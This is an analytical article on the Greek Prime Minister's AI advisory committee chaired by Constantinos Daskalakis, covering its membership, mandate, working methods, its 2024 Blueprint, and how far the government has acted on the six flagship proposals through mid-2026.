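# Constantinos Daskalakis as chair of the Greek Prime Minister's High-Level Advisory Committee on AI

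## How the committee was set up and who sat on it

The High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence is an unpaid panel of eleven experts that the Greek Prime Minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, created in autumn 2023 to advise him. Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chairs it. Its main product is a national plan that Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues published in November 2024 as *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (the Blueprint).

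Daskalakis studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In his best-known work, he helped prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is, in general, a very hard computing problem. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player in a game such that no player can gain by switching alone. His awards include the Rolf Nevanlinna Prize of the International Mathematical Union. The CV that accompanied the 2023 announcement, which Greek City Times printed, lists no earlier government post. Daskalakis is also chief scientist of Archimedes, an AI research unit in Athens that belongs to the Athena Research Center.

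### From announcement to legal act

Mitsotakis's press office announced the committee on Thursday 19 October 2023, and Greek Reporter was among the outlets that carried the text. The reason it gave was speed: the "geometric progress" of AI made an advisory committee under the Prime Minister necessary, so that the country could prepare for what the technology would bring. The members would advise on how Greece could profit from AI and how it could protect people from the inequalities and dangers that came with it. They would also draft guidelines for a long-term national strategy, with productivity, infrastructure, the climate crisis, jobs and the running of the state among its subjects. Naftemporiki's *Greece sets up High Level Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds two more tasks from the same statement: to find the areas where Greece has a competitive advantage, and to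 supply national positions for the European debate on AI rules. (The English version prints "IT" in several places where it means AI. The description that Greece later filed with the OECD, *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has the right word.)

The committee first met on Wednesday 25 October, with Mitsotakis present. Papadopoulos (2023) reports in *Greece tackles Artificial Intelligence with team of experts* that the members discussed health services, faster justice, natural disasters, teaching children about AI in schools, and what Greece could contribute to the wider negotiations over regulation. Mitsotakis asked for help "in very practical terms" with using AI as a tool of public policy, in sectors "which we can determine along the way", such as health, tax evasion, the armed forces and civil protection. He said that a pilot project on Mount Penteli, near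 Athens, had that day tested AI tools for locating fires quickly.

Five weeks later, at a party for Google's fifteenth year in Greece, Mitsotakis described a broader job for the group. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Yossi Matias* (2023), published by the Prime Minister of Greece, he said it was meant to make public policy more effective, help businesses, above all start-ups, with AI, and think about responsible regulation, including the ethics of AI. He said he had turned to scientists because Greece is "overrepresented in the AI scientific community" and the government needed to use that knowledge.

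The last step in setting up the committee was its founding decision, Y4. Prime Minister Mitsotakis signed it on 16 January 2024, and it took effect the next day, when the Government Gazette published it. The decision is titled *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Establishment, composition and operation of an Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence"). On the day he signed it, Mitsotakis also chaired a meeting on a study of how generative AI might develop in Greece up to 2030, according to in.gr's *Greek PM Convenes Top Meeting on Generative AI in the Country* (2024).

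The committee was announced and first met in October 2023, and it worked for about three months before a legal act established it in January 2024. By early December, Bernard (2023) writes in *Greek Prime Minister Appoints Marshall Professor to AI Advisory Committee*, the members had already divided the subjects among subcommittees. The founding decision does not mention this earlier work. The delay seems to have mattered little, since the members were unpaid and could only advise, but it helps to explain why sources disagree about when the committee began. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* dates it to November 2023, and Daskalakis and colleagues also count one member's service from that month.

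The idea predates the committee. Kimon Drakopoulos, a member who teaches at the University of Southern California, told Bernard about talking with Mitsotakis and his team in 2020 about building up data science and AI skills inside the Greek government. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Drakopoulos received his formal invitation in the summer of 2023, some months before the committee was announced publicly.

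In November 2024, Mitsotakis explained why he had brought the committee together, on stage with Andreas Stavropoulos, a venture capitalist and committee member. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos*, published by the Prime Minister of Greece, he says that Greece had come out of a deep financial crisis and was looking for steps that could transform it, and that many of the world's AI experts are Greek. He adds, "It seemed logical to me to bring some of these brilliant brains together." He wanted them to produce a document with specific opportunities for innovation, for government and for regulation.

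The interview was friendly. The two men say they have known each other for a long time, and they went to the same university. The committee's report was about a week from its official presentation, so it is not surprising that Mitsotakis remembered the report as the committee's purpose. His reported remarks at the first meeting were about help in particular policy areas and include no request for a document. His argument from Greek talent hardly changed between the first meeting, the Google event and a year later.

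### The advice Greece already had

Greece already had AI advisers in 2023. A scientific council on data policy and AI was at work the year before, and Gunopulos (2022), in *ΤΕΣ Πολιτικής Δεδομένων και Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, lists its fifteen members and describes meetings about once a month. Vangelis Karkaletsis, later a member of Mitsotakis's committee, was one of the council's three liaisons with another advisory body. According to his CV in Greek City Times, he also had a coordinating role in the team that was developing a national AI strategy, so work on the strategy that the new committee was to guide had already begun.

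Greece's Law 4961 of 2022 requires public bodies to assess the impact of an AI system before they start using it and to keep a register of the systems they use. It also provides for an AI observatory to track progress. The Ministry of Digital Governance, which runs the country's digital public services, described these provisions in February 2024 in its *Απάντηση επί της υπ’ αρ. 3067/7.2.2024 Ερώτησης*, a written answer to a member of parliament. The answer does not mention the new committee, which had by then been meeting for four months.

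The body most similar to the committee was the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics. It consists of eleven scientists whom the Prime Minister appoints, and its remit includes AI, according to the OECD's entry *National Bioethics and Techno-ethics Committee* (2025). In May 2023 the commission appointed its own fifteen-member high-level expert group on AI to help it write recommendations on ethics. Mitsotakis's committee covered much more than ethics and advised the Prime Minister directly.

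However, seven of Mitsotakis's eleven advisers also had a place in the commission or its expert group. Charalampos Tsekeris was vice president of the commission, and Karkaletsis was a member. Fereniki Panagopoulou, a law professor, belonged to the expert group from the start, and Drakopoulos, Vasso Kindi, Ioannis Pitas and Timos Sellis joined it in February 2024. The overlap made it easy to carry ideas from one body to the other, but it also meant that the government was hearing from fewer people than the number of committees suggests.

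### The eleven members

The posts below are mainly those in the founding decision.

| Field | Member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and data science | Constantinos Daskalakis (chair) | Professor of electrical engineering and computer science, MIT |
| Computing and data science | Kimon Drakopoulos | Associate professor of data sciences and operations, University of Southern California |
| Computing and data science | Vangelis Karkaletsis | Research director, Institute of Informatics and Telecommunications, Demokritos national research centre |
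| Computing and data science | Ioannis Pitas | Professor of informatics, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki; president of the International AI Doctoral Academy |
| Computing and data science | Timos Sellis | Director of the Archimedes research unit, Athena Research Center |
| Philosophy | Vasso Kindi | Professor of philosophy of science and analytic philosophy, University of Athens |
| Philosophy | John Tasioulas | Professor of ethics and legal philosophy, University of Oxford |
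| Law | Fereniki Panagopoulou | Assistant professor of constitutional law, data protection law and bioethics, Panteion University |
| Political economy and diplomacy | George Pagoulatos | Professor at the Athens University of Economics and Business; Greece's ambassador to the OECD |
| Venture capital | Andreas Stavropoulos | Partner at Threshold Ventures; vice chairman of Endeavor Greece; board member of the state's asset development fund |
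| Digital sociology | Charalampos Tsekeris | Vice president of the national bioethics commission; researcher at the National Centre for Social Research |

English sources also spell two of these names Kinti and Pittas. Daskalakis and colleagues list Pitas as a member only from November 2023 to April 2024 and give no reason for the departure. The committee therefore had ten members, four of them from computing, when it finished its plan.

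### What the membership made easy and what it left thin

Of the eleven members, all but Stavropoulos made their careers in universities or research centres. The committee could judge technical questions, such as what a language model can do, without relying on vendors. It could also discuss ethics without outside help, because Tasioulas directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Panagopoulou had spent eight years as a legal auditor at the Greek data protection authority. Several members worked abroad, which suited Mitsotakis's wish to draw on the diaspora.

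Some members had also worked with the Greek state. Pagoulatos had advised two prime ministers in 2011 and 2012. During the pandemic, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva, a system that estimated which travellers arriving in Greece were likely to carry COVID-19, so that border staff could test them. By Bernard's account, Eva found nearly twice as many cases as the government would otherwise have caught, and Drakopoulos had to think about privacy and transparency as well as the mathematics. This experience was highly relevant to the committee's job of advising where the state should use AI.

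Labour was the least represented area. No member had it as a main field or came from a trade union or an employers' federation, although the public did care about it. Stavropoulos told Mitsotakis that when the organisers of the November 2024 event invited questions by email, people repeatedly asked whether AI would take their jobs. The committee also had no one representing consumers or patients, whereas the bioethics commission's expert group includes the president of the Greek Patients' Association. Rights were better covered, though only through individuals. Tsekeris sits on the National Commission for Human Rights, and Panagopoulou is general secretary of a privacy association.

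Ireland set up its own AI advisory council at almost the same time. The Government of Ireland's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* describes an open call for candidates and lists civil society among the members' backgrounds. The government told the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament, that several hundred people had put themselves forward, and it promised to include expertise from the perspective of workers. The Irish members speak for themselves and not for their organisations, so the council does not represent interest groups either. In Greece the Prime Minister picked the members, and neither the announcement nor the founding decision mentions a call for candidates or any selection criteria.

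The committee also had few serving officials. Pagoulatos, an ambassador, was one, but no member came from the Ministry of Digital Governance or from the ministries of health, education or defence, which would have to act on much of the advice. Officials could attend as observers without a vote, and Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, who heads the government's long-term planning office, assisted the committee without being a member. By June 2024 the committee had a further link to the digital ministry through Karkaletsis, who was representing Greece on the EU's AI Board together with one of the ministry's general secretaries, according to the Ministry of Digital Governance's *Στο EU AI Board συμμετέχει ο Γενικός Γραμματέας Πληροφοριακών Συστημάτων* (2024). A committee of outsiders can be franker about what ministries do badly, but the people who must carry out the plan had no vote on it.

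Two Greek organisations with an obvious interest in AI but no seat on the committee wrote letters about it, and neither objected to the choice of members. In February 2024 the open-technologies body EELLAK, whose shareholders include 37 universities and research centres, welcomed the committee in *Προτάσεις για την ενσωμάτωση των αρχών της ανοιχτότητας στην εθνική στρατηγική* (2024) and urged it to back open-source AI and an open Greek language model. A member of parliament then took these proposals to the digital ministry, which answered that its own actions already matched them and again did not mention the committee. In August the digital-rights group Homo Digitalis asked Mastrogeorgiou, in *Ερωτήσεις για την Εθνική Στρατηγική και την υιοθέτηση της Πράξης* (2024), whether Greece had a national AI strategy at all and when the public would see the committee's first findings. The group was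 worried about secrecy and delay.

Drakopoulos told Bernard that the healthiest source of advice on AI is people with "minimal incentives and conflicts of interest". An unpaid panel of academics comes fairly close to that, though Stavropoulos fits the description less well because his published CV lists seats on the boards of several private companies in AI and related fields. The founding decision has no rule on declaring interests.

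Daskalakis is chief scientist at Archimedes, and Sellis is its director. The research unit began in 2021 with €21 million from the EU's recovery fund, according to the OECD, and spends it on visiting researchers, doctoral students and training. The Ministry of Digital Governance's *Απάντηση επί της υπ’ αρ. 1357 Ερώτησης του βουλευτή κ. Γεωργίου Καραμέρου* of March 2024 named it as an example of an AI centre that had already received funding. Two of the eleven advisers therefore had ties to the same publicly funded research unit while the committee was advising on AI research, among other things. This is not evidence that the posts shaped the advice, and such overlaps will often occur when a small country wants AI researchers on a panel like this. A reader of the early documents could easily have missed the overlap, because the founding decision and the CVs of October 2023 give Sellis's post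 at Archimedes but not Daskalakis's, which appears in the credits of the Blueprint a year later.

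## What the committee was asked to do and how it worked

The founding decision fills two pages of the Government Gazette and has four articles. Article 1 sets out the committee's aims and tasks, Article 2 lists its members, Article 3 contains its working rules, and Article 4 brings the decision into force.

### The mandate

Article 1 makes the committee an interdisciplinary advisory body of the Prime Minister, with a double aim. The members are to help him use AI as a tool of public policy, for the sake of competitiveness, sustainable development and prosperity, among other goals. They are also to help him deal with the consequences of very fast progress in AI while protecting human rights and freedoms. Five tasks follow:

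- chart trends in AI and the challenges it brings, in order to identify policy priorities;
- find the fields in which Greece has a competitive advantage and could lead the international debate;
- suggest ways to reconcile ethical and regulatory rules with innovation, in both the public and the private sector;
- promote Greece's national positions in the European debate on AI regulation;
- make proposals on all these subjects, on using the opportunities of AI and on protecting people from its risks, and draft guidelines for a long-term national strategy.

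The guidelines alone were to cover eight subjects, from productivity to digital sovereignty. That is a lot for eleven people with other jobs.

The last task in Article 1 was to provide guidelines for a strategy, which left the strategy itself to the government. Later descriptions give the committee a broader task. Daskalakis and colleagues write that the Prime Minister set it up "to outline a national AI strategy". The Special Secretariat of Foresight, the government's long-term planning office, says on its publication page for the Blueprint that the mission was to formulate a national policy. A clear and well-argued set of priorities would satisfy the founding decision, but a strategy would normally also need budgets, deadlines and a ministry responsible for each measure.

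The European task differs from the others because promoting national positions is usually the work of ministers and diplomats. In the OECD's entry *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee contributes such positions rather than promoting them. The task also came late, since EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in December 2023, a month before Mitsotakis signed the decision. By then, more work remained on how Greece would apply the law than on what the law should contain.

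### The rules, and what they leave out

Under Article 3, the chair convenes the committee, sets the topics of its meetings and coordinates its work. Because the committee's mandate is so wide, choosing the topics gives the chair real power. The Prime Minister may also call a meeting. Members may invite scientists, Greek officials and representatives of EU institutions or international organisations as non-voting observers. Members are unpaid.

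The committee reports to the Prime Minister at regular intervals that it sets itself, or whenever he requests a report on anything within its remit. The ministers who would have to carry out the advice do not appear in the reporting rule.

These rules are sparse for a body whose work the public might want to check, though they would suit an informal group of advisers. Four omissions stand out.

The founding decision sets no end date and no deadline for a first report. The members could take the time they needed, but nobody had to review, renew or close the committee. In July 2025, eight months after the Blueprint came out, the OECD's entry still described the committee's work in the present tense. An advisory body like this can stop meeting without any public act. There is also no rule for replacing members who leave, as Pitas did.

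Mitsotakis was not legally required to publish the committee's advice. The Special Secretariat of Foresight put the Blueprint, the committee's main product, online on 25 November 2024, the day the committee handed it to him. The public had no right to minutes, interim reports or dissenting opinions. During the previous thirteen months, outsiders could only ask for information, as Homo Digitalis did.

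The government does not have to say which proposals it accepts or rejects, or why. Anyone who wants to know has to compare the Blueprint with later laws and projects, and a resemblance does not prove that the advice caused the action. A short written response from the government would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

The decision sets no conflict-of-interest rules for members or for the outside consultant whom Article 3 allows the committee to use. It does not require them to declare outside posts, investments or research funding, or to recuse themselves from topics in which they have an interest. Readers have to work out members' interests from their CVs, as with the Archimedes posts.

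The decision also gives the committee no power to demand information from ministries. Its members depended on officials who were willing to talk to them, though the Prime Minister's backing presumably helped.

### The Special Secretariat of Foresight

The committee had no budget, so the Special Secretariat of Foresight organised it. The secretariat is part of the Presidency of the Government, the Prime Minister's central administration, and was created by Presidential Decree 19/2022, according to *Sensemaking*, a chapter of the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), which compare how well governments work.

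The OECD's entry *Special Secretariat of Foresight to the Presidency of Government* (2025) lists three tasks for the office: to detect future challenges, risks and opportunities for the country, to support the government's long-term planning, and to help Greek society take part in shaping the future. Foresight here means working through several possible futures so that policy can prepare for more than one. The office has three departments, which cover networking and training, research, and international relations.

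Yannis Mastrogeorgiou heads the Special Secretariat of Foresight. According to its *Special Secretary* page, he was the government's secretary general for communication and media from 2019 to 2022. Earlier he ran the Konstantinos Karamanlis Institute of Democracy and the think tank DIKTIO, and he advised ministers of education and development. He studied history, international relations, political economy and law. His background as a political and communications adviser complemented a committee of academics but added no experience of building public IT systems.

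The Special Secretariat of Foresight already had AI on its agenda. The publications it lists include *Generative AI Greece 2030* and research on internet use with the National Centre for Social Research (EKKE). The committee reviewed the generative AI study, which Daskalakis and colleagues cite as the work of EKKE and the Demokritos research centre. The committee members Charalampos Tsekeris and Vangelis Karkaletsis are researchers at those institutions, which makes the study less of an independent check, though such overlap is hard to avoid in a country with few specialists.

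The sources describe the office's part in the committee differently. Article 3 gives Mastrogeorgiou's name and post as the person who assists the committee, and leaves coordination to the chair. The Blueprint's credits list him under "project coordination". The Special Secretariat of Foresight's November 2024 press release credits the whole office with coordinating the committee's work. Mastrogeorgiou went a little further in April 2025, when he told an informal meeting of UN Security Council members on AI that his office "had the honor of coordinating the drafting" of the Blueprint. The Special Secretariat published the speech as *Ομιλία του Ε.Γ. Μακροπρόθεσμου Σχεδιασμού κατά την έναρξη των εργασιών του UNSC* (2025).

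These accounts are compatible if "coordinating" means arranging meetings, collecting drafts and keeping to a timetable. The English edition lists the committee's members as the authors, but none of the accounts describes who drafted which passages, so it is impossible to tell how far a government office influenced the text of the committee's advice to the government.

The office was also new, and SGI lists it among several government units whose effect on how ministries work cannot yet be judged. It could give the committee direct access to the Prime Minister's administration, but whether it could get a ministry to act on a recommendation was much less certain.

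### Accenture's free support

The committee also had help from the Greek branch of Accenture, an international consulting and technology company. Article 3 allows the committee to assign its technical and operational support to an outside consultant at no cost to the state, but does not name a company or set a procedure for choosing one.

The Blueprint's credits acknowledge the "complimentary technical and operational support of Accenture Greece". They do not specify what this involved, how many people worked on it or what it would have cost. The credits also list Kyriacos Sabatakakis for project support and thank thirty contributors, but give no employers or posts, so it is unclear which of them, if any, came from Accenture.

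Daskalakis and colleagues also cite two Accenture reports on generative AI in their desk research, alongside work by the OECD. In the chapter on innovation, they mention Accenture, with Pfizer, as a company that has set up a data science centre of excellence in Greece.

None of this is improper on its face, and the committee had no staff, so someone had to do the routine work. But Accenture sells technology services, which governments buy, so it can gain from learning early where a state plans to spend and from good relations with the state's advisers. There is no evidence that Accenture steered any recommendation. A published agreement setting out its tasks, its access to documents and any limits on bidding for related contracts would have made it much easier to judge whether its role was proper.

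### Meetings and interviews

The members divided the work among four subcommittees, which covered innovation and entrepreneurship, education and research, the regulatory framework, and AI and the state. Each subject later became a chapter of the Blueprint. The credits and the chapter on method do not show who sat on which subcommittee.

Daskalakis and colleagues write that all four subcommittees met weekly from late October 2023, though the committee's Greek edition gives the start as early November. In December 2023, Bernard described the subcommittees as meeting "bi-weekly" and the whole committee as meeting monthly. "Bi-weekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, and the schedule may have changed later. If all four subcommittees met every week for a year, they held about 200 meetings, which would be a lot of unpaid work. No minutes or attendance figures have been published to confirm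 this.

For their desk research, the members read other countries' AI strategies and studies of AI in Greece, including work by Google and the Hellenic Federation of Enterprises (SEV), a business association. They also interviewed people in six groups, and the Blueprint gives only a minimum size for each group.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Government and state officials | 20+ |
| Researchers and others in education and research | 10+ |
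| Executives of AI-focused companies, in Greece and abroad | not given |
| Founders of AI start-ups and representatives of the largest companies in Greece | 30+ |
| Representatives of different parts of the Greek government, on their use of AI and data | 15+ |
| International experts and government officials | 10+ |

The stated minimums add up to 85. The actual number of people interviewed could be lower, because the two groups from the Greek state may overlap, or higher, because the chapter gives no figure for the executives. The committee also held more than 20 meetings with representatives of European governments, but the chapter does not name the countries.

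This is a respectable effort for volunteers. The state and business account for at least 65 of the 85, but the chapter lists no separate group for trade unions, consumers, patients or civil society, and it mentions no public consultation. The interviews therefore apparently did little to make up for the lack of a labour specialist on the committee. This fits poorly with one of the Blueprint's own principles, that AI governance should reflect the views of all stakeholders, "including citizens".

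The members also held two workshops with large Greek companies in banking, energy, telecoms, retail, manufacturing, hospitality and shipping to discuss how far the companies had adopted AI. SEV and Endeavor Greece, an organisation that supports entrepreneurs, helped to arrange the workshops. Andreas Stavropoulos, a committee member, is vice chairman of Endeavor Greece. Such contacts make it much easier to bring executives together, but they also tend to favour companies that the organisers already know.

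It is often hard to see how this evidence led to a particular proposal. There is no list of interviewees and no summary of what each group wanted. Daskalakis and colleagues write that they checked their focus against national priorities and international benchmarks, but they do not explain how they settled disagreements or decided what to drop.

### The survey of 21 start-ups

The committee surveyed 21 AI start-ups that either operated in Greece or had Greek founders and operated abroad. The survey is the only part of the committee's evidence with published numbers. Seventeen of the start-ups operated in Greece, 14 in America, 11 in Europe and 6 in Asia and the Pacific, so most operated in more than one region and could compare them.

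The start-ups rated seven factors, once for conditions internationally and once for Greece. Skilled AI talent had the highest average in both ratings, at 3.7 internationally and 2.5 in Greece. The other six factors were government policy, partnerships with industry groups, academic collaborations, country-specific datasets, funding and computing resources. Their averages ranged from 2.6 to 3.5 internationally and from 1.4 to 1.9 in Greece. The chart shows Greece trailing on every factor, as the committee noted.

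It is less clear what the ratings measure. In the notes beside the chart, Daskalakis and colleagues call talent the more "critical" factor, which suggests that the start-ups rated importance. But they also write that talent is the only factor on which Greece reaches an average level, which suggests that the start-ups rated how good conditions are. They do not explain the scale. A midpoint of 2.5 would fit a scale from 0 to 5 or from 1 to 4, but on the common scale from 1 to 5, even talent would fall below the middle.

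The Blueprint cites both this survey and the interviews with large companies in treating the supply of skilled people as what matters most to companies deciding where to invest in AI. If the ratings describe conditions, though, Greece does best on talent. It trails the international figure there by 1.2 points, slightly less than the average gap of 1.4, and trails by 1.6 to 1.9 points on three other factors. Talent may still deserve to come first, because a start-up can do little without it, but the ratings alone do not show that. The same start-ups also ranked cheaper computing among the top things a country could offer them.

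With 21 respondents, one company that changes its answer by a full point moves the average by about 0.05. The spread of answers matters more, but the Blueprint does not report it. If answers typically lay about a point from the average, the margin of error for a random sample of this size would be nearly half a point either way. A difference between 1.6 and 1.8 would then be too small to support ranking Greece's weaker factors against one another. The gap between Greece and the international ratings is much harder to dismiss, since it is at least one point on all seven factors.

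The sample was also not random. The committee describes the companies as "leading" but does not say how it chose them or how many declined to answer. All of them had a tie to Greece, so the survey cannot show why a foreign company with no such tie would stay away. Start-ups also stand to gain from grants, cheap computing and friendly rules. Their answers are good evidence of what a group of well-informed founders found lacking in Greece in 2024 or shortly before, but poor evidence about Greek business as a whole. Most Greek companies do not build AI and would mainly need help using it.

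## What the committee recommended and what the government did

On 25 November 2024 the committee presented the Blueprint to Mitsotakis. They mostly discussed attracting investors in advanced technology, according to Naftemporiki's *High-Level Advisory Committee on AI proposes 6 flagship projects*. The members told him that the first investors' success could act as a "beacon" for other companies.

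A week later, Mitsotakis brought up the plan in London, at a workshop on AI in government organised by the Tony Blair Institute. Mastrogeorgiou and the digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, were with him. Mitsotakis stressed that the government's next step was to implement the plan, according to his office's summary, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ participation in a workshop on artificial intelligence*. The commitment was clear but very general, and the summary mentions no particular proposal, budget or deadline.

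### A plan for a latecomer

Daskalakis and colleagues call Greece "a relative latecomer to the AI space". Other countries lead in technology, market share and skilled people, and Greece is too small to outspend them. The committee therefore wanted a strategy with "leapfrogging potential", which would let Greece skip stages other countries went through. Its clearest example is health records. Greece still has to digitise many of them, so it could design them for AI from the start without worrying about compatibility with older systems.

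Being late helps less than it might appear if old systems are already in place and don't fit together. The committee's own chapter on the state describes a highly fragmented health system whose data sit in separate institutions, and it rates civil protection's readiness for AI as low.

The case for building on Greek talent is stronger. The committee cites a count in which 11% of the European researchers with work chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, were of Greek origin. The count covers only one conference in one year, but it supports the view that Greece has more trouble keeping good researchers than producing them.

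Eight principles guide the plan: human dignity, human flourishing, pluralism, participation, transparency, oversight, adaptability and international cooperation. Most would fit any European AI strategy. Human flourishing is more demanding because it rules out treating AI as a way to replace human work solely to cut costs. The Blueprint also recommends automating routine paperwork, but the committee does not explain how a ministry should apply this principle when it does so.

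The four main chapters contain 48 numbered proposals, with no cost estimates and almost no deadlines. Some support measures that the government had already started, so progress on those measures is weak evidence of the committee's influence. For example, the committee asks for faster progress on a recently enacted visa for technology workers, and it welcomes a joint IT corps in the armed forces and a Center for Defense Innovation, both of which are in a May 2024 law.

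### The six flagship programmes

The committee asked the government to support six flagship programmes. Two accounts help show their progress. The OECD's country note on Greece, based on a survey and interviews from 2024, covers the period just after the Blueprint came out. The Ministry of Digital Governance gave a later account on 5 June 2026, in a written answer to the MP Frangiskos Parasyris, *Απάντηση επί της υπ’ αρ. 2475-27.5.2026 Ερώτησης* (2026).

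| Flagship programme | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data governance and AI strategy units | Partly done | The government created one of the two proposed units, in altered form, in July 2025 |
| 2. AI research and education institute | Unclear | The OECD lists it without a start year or funding |
| 3. AI education platform | Unclear | The OECD lists it without a start year or funding; the government offers a free guide to AI |
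| 4. AI ecosystems, including an AI Factory | Partly done | Greece won an EU AI Factory, but its supercomputer was not yet running in June 2026 |
| 5. Greek language and culture data space | Unclear | Greece has joined related EU projects; the ministry does not mention a data space |
| 6. Global AI ethics forum and democracy observatory | Unclear | The ministry mentions neither |

"Unclear" means that neither account reports a start. Work may still have begun, since an answer to one member of parliament need not cover everything and the government may have acted after June.

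The institute is probably the most ambitious of the six programmes. The committee wanted a new graduate school and research centre with its own law, a substantial endowment and perhaps a well-known foreign university as a partner. It would train researchers and advise the government on national priorities. The Blueprint does not say how large the endowment should be or who should pay most of it, which makes the programme hard to begin.

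The committee wanted the education platform to be a shared online space for courses by experts from universities and companies. The state would subsidise access for students and other groups, and authors would earn money according to how much people used their material. The closest match in the ministry's answer so far is a free guide, "Artificial Intelligence for All", which the Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance produced with the Special Secretariat of Foresight and the national research council. The guide is useful and covers everyday life, work and learning, but it is much smaller than what the committee had in mind. The committee also wanted the platform to host AI competitions. The OECD lists a national one for school pupils that the Archimedes research unit announced in 2024, though not as part of any platform.

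The data space is meant to address a weakness of language models, which learn mostly from English text on the internet and so handle Greek and Greek culture less well. Developers often try to fix this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small Greek dataset. The committee argues that the result is often superficial and that Greece needs a large, well-chosen and properly licensed body of Greek material, which could also be used to train new models. Greece takes part in two EU projects, LLMs4EU and LLM Bridge, that aim to extend open models to Greek, but it still needs to collect the data and settle who may use it.

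The ethics forum would run courses, hold an annual high-level meeting and track how AI affects democracy around the world. The OECD describes a planned AI observatory, but its job is to monitor Greece's own strategy with performance indicators. Greek law had also provided for a national observatory since 2022, so this is not the committee's observatory for democracy.

### From two proposed offices to one secretariat

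For the first flagship programme, the committee proposed creating a Chief AI Strategy Officer and a Data and AI Office. The strategy officer would work in the Prime Minister's Office, set priorities and coordinate the ministries. The committee argued that the officer should be close to the Prime Minister because the job needed a view of the whole government and support at the highest level. The Data and AI Office, most naturally part of the Ministry of Digital Governance, would catalogue the state's data, set common formats, control access and build AI systems. Data officers in the other ministries would be its contacts.

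About eight months later, the government created a single body, the Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance, which answers directly to the digital minister. Mitsotakis, Papastergiou and a deputy finance minister signed its founding decision, number 1961, *Σύσταση Ειδικής Γραμματείας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης και Διακυβέρνησης Δεδομένων* (2025), on 16 July 2025. The decision took effect the next day. The secretariat has one directorate for AI, another for data governance and a separate department for managing projects. Its head serves a three-year term and can approve spending of up to €1 million on a project.

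The new secretariat can do much of what the committee wanted from the Data and AI Office. It applies the rules on public data, helps public bodies with AI projects and keeps a register of such projects across the public sector. It also does part of the strategy officer's job by coordinating the bodies that carry out the national AI strategy. But because it sits inside one ministry, it has less authority in a disagreement with another, such as health or defence, than an officer in the Prime Minister's Office would have had.

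The decision puts the extra cost at about €94,000 a year. That would pay for very few people, so the secretariat must depend mainly on staff and project money from elsewhere in the ministry.

The Blueprint may well have affected the timing or the choice to put AI and data in one office, but Greece would probably have needed some such office anyway. The decision's preamble cites earlier laws, national strategies and EU rules, but neither the committee nor the Blueprint. This is weak evidence against the committee's influence, since a Greek decision of this kind mainly lists its legal basis. The government also had other reasons to act. By 31 January 2025 the ministry was already explaining a data governance bill in *Ερωτήσεις – Απαντήσεις για το νομοσχέδιο* (2025). The bill was mainly meant to apply a 2022 EU regulation, but it also included a wider reform of public-sector data, a field in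 which the ministry admitted Greece was behind. The EU AI Act created more work of the same kind.

By June 2026 the secretariat had a new national open data portal running and was working on a common system for classifying the state's data. In May 2026 it signed an agreement on joint AI projects with the Athena Research Center, according to the center's *Signing of a Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Athena is the parent of Archimedes, so the research organisation of Daskalakis and Sellis is now a formal partner of the office that carries out AI policy.

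### The AI Factory

The committee's most concrete request was for Greece to compete for one of the EU's AI Factories. It wanted the centre to offer companies shared data, attractive premises, legal protection for tests and cheap computing, including time on Daedalus, a national supercomputer then under construction. It suggested concentrating on a few fields, such as health, language and culture, and sustainability and energy.

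Greece won its bid to host an AI Factory. The OECD lists the Greek centre, Pharos, as one of seven AI Factories in the EU, with €30 million in funding, and calls it a flagship project under the Blueprint. Pharos covers the same three fields. AMNA's *Agencies collaborating on the Greek AI Factory hold first meeting*, which reports on the partners' meeting at the ministry, also lists them.

The dates make the committee's role harder to judge. The OECD gives 2024 as the start year for Pharos, and the Blueprint came out only five weeks before that year ended. That is too little time to prepare a bid for a supercomputing centre, so the government must have been working on it before the committee published its advice. The members may have recommended the bid privately during the previous year, and the matching fields suggest that the committee and the government were at least talking to each other.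 But the competition and its rules came from the EU, and work on Daedalus had begun in 2023. The public evidence shows at most that the committee backed the bid and perhaps helped to shape it.

A year later the government wanted to give the centre a legal basis. Minutes from 15 December 2025 show that a standing committee of parliament was examining a bill to found a Greek AI Factory. The ministry's June 2026 answer describes Pharos as one of its two main AI projects but does not mention a founding law, so it is unclear whether the bill passed.

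The other main project, the Daedalus supercomputer, is late. In the Blueprint, the committee expected it to be ready in 2025, but in June 2026 the ministry expected it to start operating before the end of that year. The delay matters because cheap computing was a large part of what the AI Factory was supposed to offer start-ups. The ministry also intends to support a second AI Factory in northern Greece, for farming and energy.

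### The law applying the EU AI Act

The committee wanted Greece to apply the EU AI Act quickly and to place itself on the "more business-friendly end of the spectrum". It also wanted a new, independent supervisory authority within a year. The authority would protect human rights, promote innovation, supervise AI systems and advise lawmakers. These duties can conflict, since a supervisor that is also supposed to attract companies has a reason to be lenient with them. In the same chapter, the committee warned that the Act may not protect fundamental rights well enough, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to apply it in a business-friendly way.

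The government took longer than the committee had hoped. The cabinet had approved a bill by early June 2026, and the ministry said that month that Greece would still be among the first EU countries to put the rules into national law. In July, Papastergiou called the bill "extremely necessary and useful" (Dounis, *Παπαστεργίου: Τι διασφαλίζει το ν/σ για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Parliament passed it on 16 July (Cretalive, *Υπερψηφίστηκε το σχέδιο Νόμου για το Εθνικό Εφαρμοστικό Πλαίσιο*, 2026), almost twenty months after the Blueprint.

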